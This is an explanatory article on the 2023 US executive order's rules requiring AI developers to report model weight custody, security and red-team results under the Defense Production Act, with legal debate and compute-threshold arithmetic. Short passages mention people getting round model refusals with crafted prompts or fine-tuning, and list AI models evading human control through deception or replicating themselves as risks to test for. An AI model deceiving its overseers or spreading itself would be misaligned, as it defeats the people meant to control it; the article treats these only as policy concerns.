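# Model weight custody and security reporting under the 2023 US executive order on AI

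## What the order asked and why model weights mattered

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also required private companies developing the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. They had to report what they were training, how their models had done in safety tests, who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information.

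The Commerce Department used this authority once, for a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September 2024 proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. The reporting requirement for model weights needs the most explanation, because it is not obvious to a newcomer why the government should care who holds a file of numbers.

### Weights, and what a copy is worth

A language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, turns the user's text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. To set the weights, the developer starts from arbitrary values and runs enormous amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the values a little at a time, until the model predicts text well. The weights stay fixed once training stops, and anyone who loads them into a suitable program has the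 same model.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the survey, later proposed a more technical definition, "the numerical parameters used in the layers of a neural network" (Federal Register, 2024). The models that concerned the government had at least tens of billions of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, twenty billion weights take up about 40 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The weights of the largest models at the time took up on the order of terabytes.

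A thief would want a model's weights because copying the file is much cheaper than producing it, as RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, argued in a report on protecting weights from theft. The weights are the end product of everything that makes a powerful model hard to build, including the data, the computing power and the algorithmic improvements. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout into which the weights fit, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes, about four for every three words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.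 The architecture is a much smaller secret that many engineers have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

The price per token slightly understates what it would cost a thief to run a stolen frontier model (one at or near the best of its day). The price assumes specialized chips in steady use, and a model of several terabytes will not run on an ordinary computer. This is a small obstacle for a state intelligence service but could be a serious one for a lone hobbyist.

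The weights of a Meta language model appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that press coverage placed near GPT-4 in performance. A developer cannot delete copies that other people hold, and according to RAND, at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control.

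Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. A file of terabytes is slow to move, which makes a transfer easier to notice, and most staff can use a model through an interface without being able to read the whole file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a company can isolate its weights as a separate digital object and keep them on secured servers. An official can therefore expect a fairly definite answer about where a company's weights are and who can open them, but much less so about its know-how.

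### Theft and misuse through a company's own service

Most people use a powerful model as a hosted service. They send text to machines that the developer controls, the model runs there, and the answer comes back, so the weights never leave those machines. Someone can ask for help with a cyberattack this way, but the developer can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts, and patch the system when a trick for evading the refusals starts to spread.

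The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, notes that users of closed models can get round some safeguards with cleverly written prompts, or by fine-tuning the model (giving it further training on their own examples) through the developer's interface. Even so, the developer can see what is going on and has another chance to respond.

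Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot log their use or close their account. They can also train the model further to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. NTIA notes that developers who publish their weights "cannot rescind access to the weights" or moderate their use, and that people who already have the file can still share it by other routes if a hosting site takes it down. A thief has the same technical control over the model as someone who downloads published weights, but the developer may not find out about the theft for some time, if at all.

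Section 4.6 of the 2023 order dealt separately with the deliberate publication of model weights. In it, Biden acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation" from widely available weights as well as security risks such as the removal of safeguards, and he told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back within 270 days. RAND similarly leaves published models out of its analysis, since guarding one copy is pointless once everyone can have one.

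The order's definitions counted a model as dangerous enough to report even if customers received it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. The order gives no reason for this, but the risk of theft may also explain it. Such safeguards restrain customers but do little to stop someone who has the weights and can retrain the model.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks,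 and evading human control through deception. Because nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, the order provisionally based the reporting requirement on the amount of computing power used in training.

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require these companies to report "on an ongoing basis" on their current and planned training of such models, and on the physical and cybersecurity measures they used to protect the integrity of the training process "against sophisticated threats". The concern here is tampering, because an intruder who alters the training data or code could change how the finished model behaves without stealing anything.

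Section 4.2(a)(i)(B) of the order required companies to report the "ownership and possession" of the weights of any dual-use foundation model they had, and the physical and cybersecurity measures they had taken to protect those weights. The main concern was that the weights could be copied.

Companies also had to hand over results from red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system or try to draw harmful behavior out of it, along with a description of what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests within 270 days, which meant by late July 2024. Until then companies had to report whatever tests they had run in four areas:

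- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons;
- discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of ways to exploit them;
- use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

The test results and the weights item both help assess the risk of model theft, because test results indicate how much harm a stolen copy could do and security measures give some idea of how hard a copy would be to steal. A government that received only the test results would know which models to worry about but not who else might get hold of them.

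When BIS restated these duties in its 2024 proposal, it listed other information on safety, reliability or national security concerns as a further subject that was part of section 4.2(a)(i). This broad category does not appear in the order's text.

### Clusters and foreign cloud customers

Section 4.2(a)(ii) created a separate reporting requirement for companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above a set capacity. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement did not cover model weights. A data center operator that trained no models of its own would report only its cluster, while a developer with its own cluster would report under both the developer and cluster requirements.

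Section 4.2(c) concerned foreign customers of US cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring a provider to report when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model that could serve malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and the training run. Biden based this provision on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on economic measures in national emergencies, rather than on the DPA. The provision did not require the provider to find out where the finished weights went.

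### Who acted, and when

The President directed the Secretary of Commerce to set up the reporting scheme. The job went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which already ran mandatory surveys of defense-related industries under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA).

- On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the order and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting requirements.
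- On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule for quarterly reporting and invited comments until 11 October.
- On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order. It was the 59th of 78 actions on the list in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

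The order was in force for a little under fifteen months. Early press coverage focused on safety tests. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported on 29 January that companies now had to share vital information with Commerce, including test results, but did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. His article does not mention weights. BIS gave the date of the survey in its September proposal.

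### A duty to report, with no minimum level of protection

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". Section 4.2(a) set no such bar, since it required information about protection but no minimum level of it. As the weights item was worded, a developer that kept its weights on a poorly secured server could comply by reporting that. Nothing in the section required it to fix the server, and a poor report did not stop it from training or releasing a model. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told NIST to write guidelines on secure development, with the aim of "promoting consensus industry standards", but section 4.2 did not make them binding.

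There was a case for starting with reporting rather than a binding minimum. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure the security of model weights. The following year, RAND developed a scale of five security levels set against increasingly capable attackers. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and noted occasional significant disagreements among them. To set a binding minimum in October 2023, the government would have had to settle such disagreements itself, for models that few people outside the companies had examined.

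A list of security measures is hard to interpret without a standard to judge it against. RAND argues that companies and policymakers need a shared understanding of how much security particular measures actually provide. Two developers might both report encryption and restricted access, yet one might be open to an intruder whom the other would keep out. The order left that judgment to the officials who read the answers.

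BIS wrote in the Federal Register that information on cybersecurity would let the government determine "which models are secure enough to be integrated" into products essential to national defense, and whether it needed to take further action. In that passage, BIS said it was worried that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on. It mentioned theft of models only once, later in the same argument, when explaining why it wanted the results of safety tests.

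## The legal power to demand the information

A US president can use an executive order to make a private company answer questions only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him the authority. For section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the first months of the Korean War. Most of the act concerns the production of goods, but Biden used section 705, a less familiar provision that gives the President the power to collect information.

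### Section 705 and the meaning of "national defense"

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require people to file reports and keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Under the U.S. Code text, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act.

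In December 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the President may use this power to collect information for "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base could support the national defense. The industrial base is roughly the companies and facilities that could supply defense programs. BIS cited both this sentence and the older, more general grant of power when it proposed quarterly reports for AI developers.

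Congress also required the President to issue regulations ensuring that an inquiry begins only after officials have defined its scope and purpose and confirmed that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

The power's reach depends on the term "national defense", which Congress defined to include much more than the armed forces. The definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness under the federal disaster relief law and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the term meant military and atomic energy operations in 1950. Congress added energy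 production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In its 2024 proposal, BIS quoted only the first sentence of the definition and left out critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure might have given it a second argument, since the DPA's definition of that term includes vital "cyber-based" systems. Mehra considers whether model weights could qualify and concludes that they do not, because the act's structure and history concern supply constraints and tangible needs.

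### From the President to BIS

In the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), President Barack Obama delegated his DPA powers to the heads of federal departments. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a law firm's note on a later amendment, calls that order the government's "longstanding operating manual" for the act. Section 104 of the 2012 order gives the Commerce Department its power to study the industrial base, and section 802 gives the Secretary of Commerce the President's authority to decide whether to release confidential answers. The Secretary delegated these powers to BIS. In 2023, Biden therefore told Commerce to use an existing legal power on a new industry rather than creating a new power.

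BIS had already set out how it used that power in July 2015, when it published regulations as part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations and explained them in the Federal Register (2015). The draft had drawn two public comments. One suggested that the DPA was "outdated and unnecessary", and BIS replied that this was a matter for Congress. The other discussed insurance law and the rights of corporations, which were unrelated to the surveys. Eight years later, 20 state attorneys general objected when Biden applied the same power to AI companies.

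Under part 702, BIS usually acts on a request from another agency, such as the Department of Defense. The two agencies choose survey recipients who are likely to have relevant information, which can include suppliers several transactions removed from the finished product. Recipients can be universities and nonprofits as well as businesses, so nonprofit status would not exempt a developer.

### What a company risked by refusing

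Part 702, as published on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website, requires everyone who receives a survey to return a complete and adequate answer by the deadline in the covering letter. Giving totals where BIS asked for specifics counts as a failure to comply. So does withholding an answer because of a private non-disclosure agreement, since the duty to answer overrides private contracts. A developer that stored its weights with a cloud provider could not have used a confidentiality clause in the hosting contract as a reason to leave questions blank.

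BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has nothing to do with the subject of the survey, closed more than 12 months earlier, or has been in business for less than a year. It may also excuse anyone for whom compliance would be impractical. The exemption for new businesses is discretionary, but it could matter because a well-funded start-up can begin training a large model within months of being founded.

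If a recipient does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, but it is still trivial next to the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4, so the prison term and the prospect of contempt were the serious threats.

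Who would go to prison was less clear. At a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, recorded in full in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the penalty would fall on the chief executive or the board. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness the Democratic minority had invited, said that enforcement needed more clarification. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of the order, had no answer either. The statute covers "any person" who willfully fails to do what it requires, and the DPA defines a person to include both individuals and corporations. A prosecutor would have had to show who in the company had deliberately withheld the answer.

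### The confidentiality rule

Section 705(d) bars the government from disclosing information if the President deems it confidential or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, so a company does not have to ask. Officials may release an answer only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

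BIS explained in 2015 that its definition of "confidential" was separate from the system for classifying national security information. A description of where a company kept its weights and how it guarded them would have been legally protected from disclosure, but it would not have become classified merely because BIS held it. Critics feared that the reports would leak. The confidentiality rule is also an obstacle for anyone who sues to obtain the companies' answers.

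Congress did not specify in section 705(d) whether showing an answer to another federal agency counts as disclosing it. A paragraph on the records of a 1950s price-control office mentioned other agencies, but Congress deleted it in 1992. The question has some practical importance because much of the government's expertise in defending computer systems against foreign intelligence services is outside the Commerce Department.

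### An answer but not a security measure

The DPA is better known for its power over production. Title I lets the President make companies fill government orders first, and Title III lets him use loans and subsidies to expand capacity. Trump used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct General Motors, General Electric and others to make ventilators. In 2022 Biden made suppliers fill infant formula producers' orders first during a shortage. The U.S. Code (2023) places section 705 separately from these powers, under "General Provisions".

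Section 705 gives officials no power to change how a company works. They could ask a developer whether it encrypted its weights and seek a court order if it refused to answer, but they could not order it to encrypt them. Section 4.2 set no minimum security standard because the power Biden had chosen did not allow one.

The production powers probably would not have served him better. They work through contracts, orders and financial incentives, and nobody has settled how far they reach into how a company runs an AI model. In February 2026, AP reported that Defense Department officials had threatened to use the DPA to gain wider use of Anthropic's models against the company's wishes. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no president had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. A general order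 to AI developers on guarding their weights would also have been new.

### BIS's argument from the defense industry

To use section 705 on AI developers, BIS had to connect their models to the industrial base. It did so in the Federal Register in September 2024, starting with the developers' potential customers. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve maneuverability and accuracy. Makers of satellites and radar used it to capture signals and filter out noise, and cybersecurity companies used it to respond faster to attacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further. It argued that American defense companies would have to use these models to stay competitive, because other countries were building them into their own defenses. Congress had written into the DPA that the industrial base's international competitiveness affects its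 ability to support the national defense.

BIS reasoned that if defense companies were going to depend on these models, the government had to know how many developers there were and what they were building, so that it could step in if too few suitable models were on the way. BIS asked for test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could injure or kill people, and about developers' cybersecurity resources because it worried about tampering.

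BIS's evidence was thin in places. For existing uses it relied largely on announcements and marketing pages from companies such as Shield AI, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, and its claims about foundation models were predictions. But its prediction that the military would want such models has held up well. By February 2026, according to AP, Anthropic was the last of its peers not supplying its technology to a new internal US military network.

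BIS's argument covers some parts of the weights item better than others. A contractor whose product depends on a model needs to know whether an intruder could tamper with that model. Theft is a harder case, because copying the weights leaves the original intact and the contractor's product still works. The danger is that an adversary now has the same model. BIS addressed this in the final step of its argument, saying that the government had to prepare the defense industry for hostile use of such models and might need to ensure safeguards against their theft. This is a matter of national defense in the everyday sense, but it is further from the question of what American industry can supply. BIS gave no separate reason for asking who owned and possessed the weights. One possible reason is that a contractor relying on a model would need to know who has the right and the means to keep supplying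 it.

### No war and no shortage

Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, asked what the new powers had to do with defense production. She said the country was not at war, and if AI was an emergency it was not a temporary one, so the powers had no natural end. She cited the letter in which 20 attorneys general told the Secretary of Commerce that the DPA allowed the government to promote production but not to act as a gatekeeper for new technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, took a similar position in a formal comment on the proposed rule. On 7 October 2024, it called on BIS to withdraw the rule, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* news page.

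Bullock's post for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), is the fullest defense of BIS's legal position. He summarizes the foundation's argument as a claim that the DPA is an emergency statute, unsuitable for non-emergency purposes with no direct link to defense production. He points out that presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes for decades, including to keep natural gas flowing to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to block acquisitions that would have given Chinese companies a stake in American semiconductor firms. These examples support his case less than he suggests, because neither involved section 705. The power to block foreign takeovers, for instance, comes from a 1988 amendment. The examples do show how loosely presidents have read the act as a whole.

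The statute's text better answers the claim about emergencies, because section 705 does not require one. Even Mehra, who thinks Biden exceeded his authority, quotes the DPA's aim of meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". The case for reserving section 705 for wartime was once stronger. Bullock recalls that when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses. Congress added the sentence on industry studies in 2003 and did not limit it to wartime.

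Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the production argument at the hearing. He said that the United States led the world in AI, so nothing threatened the supply, and that section 4.2 would not increase it anyway. When asked what the order directed companies to produce, he said it was documents full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information. This would be a good objection to an order under Title I, but it is a weak one against section 705, because officials study an industry to find out whether it has a supply problem, and they could hardly be required to prove the problem before asking for information.

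Thierer and Chilson also told the subcommittee that they knew of no earlier case in which a president had used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production, but there had been many. A whole part of the federal regulations covered BIS's use of the act for this purpose, and Bullock notes that BIS had assessed the artificial intelligence industry in 1994. Chilson's narrower objection stands up better. He said Biden was using the act to regulate, by making a technology safer or more limited, when earlier presidents had used it to secure supplies. BIS's account of defense companies' needs came six months after the hearing and is best read as a reply to that objection.

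Mehra makes the more careful legal case. She accepts that section 705's wording gives the President broad discretion, but only for purposes within the DPA, and she finds no adequate link between section 4.2 and national defense. The reasons she attributes to Biden include algorithmic discrimination, the labeling of AI-generated content and the displacement of workers. These come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, and BIS did not rely on them. She also argues that AI is not in short supply, citing market revenues of more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

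She takes her legal test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal purchasing case in which the appeals court in Washington looked for a clear "nexus" between a president's order and the purposes of the law he had invoked. In her view, a lawful AI order would have to address specific threats and tangible defense needs. Yet she thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if the President framed it as a defense against foreign adversaries. Such a requirement would be close to the weights item in Biden's order. She therefore objects more to Biden's reasons and the breadth of his order than to the idea that a developer might have to tell the government how well it guards a model.

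### Whether Congress should have decided

At the time of the hearing, Congress was considering 28 bills on AI. Chilson argued that the DPA did not allow the President to get ahead of Congress. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared this concern about the separation of powers. Representative Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that none of the 28 had become law and that few bills of any kind were passing. He said that a Congress that failed to act left a vacuum for the President to fill. Timmons answered that slowness in Congress gave the President no right to legislate.

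Timmons was right that a president does not gain statutory power because a bill has stalled. The better reply to Chilson is that Congress had already legislated by passing section 705 and amending it in 2003. Whether Congress foresaw questions about neural networks is a separate matter, and Bullock himself would prefer a law that explicitly authorized the reports.

Mehra identifies two Supreme Court decisions that might have threatened the scheme. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court refused to let President Truman seize the steel mills during the Korean War. But Truman had no statute authorizing the seizure, whereas Biden could point to section 705. *West Virginia v. EPA* is the leading case on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it. Courts have mostly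 applied the doctrine to agency rules, but Mehra thinks they might extend it to executive orders. She predicts heavy compliance costs and delayed products, and cites 694 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024 as a sign of political importance.

The reporting burden looks small for a major question. BIS estimated that the proposed reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, about the working time of two or three full-time employees. No company would have had to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. BIS may well have underestimated the paperwork, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. The political argument is stronger, but those state bills concerned AI regulation of every kind, and a confidential report from a few large developers is a small part of that subject.

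Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging technology. Thierer thought so, and Chilson complained that the order contained no limiting principle. BIS never really answered this. Its argument that officials must know about a technology because it will end up in defense products would apply to most general-purpose technologies. In practice, the limit is that section 705 only lets officials require confidential answers. Bullock concedes that critics can reasonably call the novel use of the DPA bad policy, but he finds it much harder to argue reasonably that it was illegal.

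### From a single survey to standing reports

Bullock also acknowledges that officials had mainly used section 705 for one-off assessments, which covered a fixed period and produced a long document about an industry. The January 2024 survey resembled these assessments. But the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September had no end date, and BIS could have added new questions as the technology changed. According to Bullock, BIS wanted current information for policy decisions rather than material for a single study.

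He replies that nothing in the DPA prevents a continuous survey, and the wording largely supports him. The President may act "by regulation" and may require both reports and record-keeping, terms that naturally describe a continuing duty. Congress also wrote that the authority "includes" industry studies, so it may not be limited to them.

Two other passages favor the critics. Congress required officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using the power, which is difficult when they reserve the right to ask about anything relevant that comes up later. BIS's regulations also define a survey as a request that supports both the assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". A quarterly filing that leads to no study does not easily fit that definition. BIS answered that progress in AI called for an "ongoing assessment" of the industry,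 and it proposed a new section of part 702 for the purpose. BIS could change its own regulations but not the condition Congress had set on scope, so that condition would have been a challenger's best argument.

The change would also have affected the penalties. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, explains that under the existing regulations nobody had to report anything until BIS sent a survey. The proposal would have required developers to report without being asked, but it contained no penalty of its own, and the firm doubted that it would be very effective. Part 702 punishes people who fail to answer a request they have received, so it is hard to apply to a company that BIS has never contacted. Section 705(c) of the statute fills some of the gap by making it a crime to willfully fail to do something a regulation requires,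 whether or not BIS has asked first.

### No known court ruling

No court appears to have ruled on whether section 705 could support the reporting scheme. Politicians and commentators widely discussed a lawsuit after Biden signed the order, but when Bullock reviewed the dispute in October 2024 he cited no case. He wrote that the plaintiff would probably have to be one of the leading AI developers, since only they had to report. Several had commented on the proposed rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for changes, but none objected to mandatory reporting in principle. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. The advocacy groups and attorneys general who did object did not have to report. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration dropped it. Trump revoked the order less than three months later.

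## Which models and clusters triggered reporting

Section 705 let BIS question companies, but officials still had to decide which ones. In the 2023 order, Biden described the dangerous kind of model in words and told Commerce to use the amount of computing used in training as the test until it set its own technical conditions. The computing thresholds therefore largely determined which companies' weights the government would learn about.

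### The legal definition

Under section 3(k) of the order, as the Federal Register printed it, a dual-use foundation model has five features:

- its training data are broad;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of raw material such as text, without people labeling the examples;
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
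- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts with weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. It introduces them with "such as by", so a model that threatened the economy in some other way could also qualify.

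The definition would have been hard to apply on its own because the order has no measure of "easily" or "high levels of performance". For most large models of the time, a company's lawyers would have struggled to say firmly whether the model met the definition.

### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, reporting applied to:

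- any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- any model whose training used primarily biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, and took more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if its machines sat in a single data center on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

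An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The order covered operations on both integers (whole numbers) and floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals), so a developer could not get under the threshold by switching from one to the other. The machines in a cluster had to be "transitively connected", meaning that data could pass between any two of them, directly or through other machines.

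The order leaves unclear how the definition and the thresholds fit together. The duty in section 4.2(a) falls on companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, but section 4.2(b) applies it to "any model" above the threshold. On the plainest reading, developers had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whether or not it could help anyone build a weapon, and did not have to report a model below that threshold, however dangerous it was.

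The lower threshold for biological models supports this reading. A model trained mainly on gene or protein sequences has not learned from broad data in any ordinary sense. It is not applicable across a wide range of contexts, and it may have fewer than tens of billions of parameters. If biological models also had to meet the definition, the lower threshold would have covered almost none of them.

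Section 4.2(c), which covered foreign customers of US cloud providers, combined the model and cluster conditions. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a provider would have to report a training run only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ specification. The section set no lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

### What BIS proposed to change

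In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published revised reporting conditions in the Federal Register for public comment, keeping the threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations.

| Condition | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
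| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No condition |
| One multiply-accumulate | No counting rule | Two operations |

A data center with a 200 Gbit/s network would have counted under the order but not under the proposed rule. Unlike the order, the rule would have counted machines in several buildings as one cluster if a fast enough network linked them. BIS did not explain either change.

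"Without sparsity" means that BIS wanted the peak speed a chip reaches without skipping calculations in which one of the numbers is zero. Some chips can skip these calculations, and manufacturers quote a higher peak for that case.

BIS also specified how to count operations. Training consists mostly of multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a third (D = A × B + C in BIS's notation). Chips often do this in one step, but BIS counted it as two operations, in line with what it called industry conventions. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ multiply-accumulates would therefore have counted as 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and triggered a report, although a developer who counted each one as a single operation would have thought the run was well below the 10²⁶ threshold.

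Neither Biden nor BIS specified the numerical precision at which to measure a cluster's speed, although chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the 10²⁰ threshold at 16 bits but only about 51,000 at 8 bits, so a company with 70,000 could have argued either that it had to report or that it didn't.

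### The arithmetic of a reportable run

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, has a theoretical maximum of 100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the cluster threshold. An H100 has roughly this peak at 16 bits.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they achieve only part of their peak. This share is called utilization, and Epoch AI assumes 20 to 60 percent. At 35 percent, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ takes about 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days. The general formula is:

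**days = threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)**

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 20 percent utilization the same run takes about 58 days, and at 60 percent about 19.

The model and cluster thresholds applied independently. Epoch AI puts the typical length of the largest training runs at 100 days. At 35 percent utilization, about 33,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each could reach 10²⁶ operations in that time. A developer could thus train a reportable model on a cluster a third of the reportable size. The cloud provision would not have covered a foreign customer renting such a cluster, because it also required the cluster to meet the size threshold.

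Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at about $24,000 to $48,000, including the server and network. A reportable cluster of 100,000 would have cost $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, so 100 chips, costing $2.4 million to $4.8 million, could reach it in the same 33 days. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, and BIS's definition of a company expressly included academic institutions and research centers.

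Someone without access to a developer's hardware records can estimate the training operations for a typical language model as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiply-accumulate per parameter, which counts as two operations, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If each multiply-accumulate counted as one operation, the factor would be three.

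*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the active parameters times the training tokens is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the study's figure of 3 × 10²⁴ and about 3 percent of the reporting threshold. A model trained on the same data would have needed more than 1.1 trillion active parameters per token to trigger a report.

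### How many companies and models

BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also said that the 10²⁶ threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 review by Epoch AI. BIS's estimated range is surprisingly wide, since it includes zero even though BIS had issued its survey eight months earlier, and BIS did not explain it. The proposed rule would have covered American citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States, so it would not have counted a foreign developer with no presence there.

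The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. If training took about 100 days, it must have started by late November 2024, while the order was still in force. The quarterly reports that BIS had proposed would have covered such a run before the model's release.

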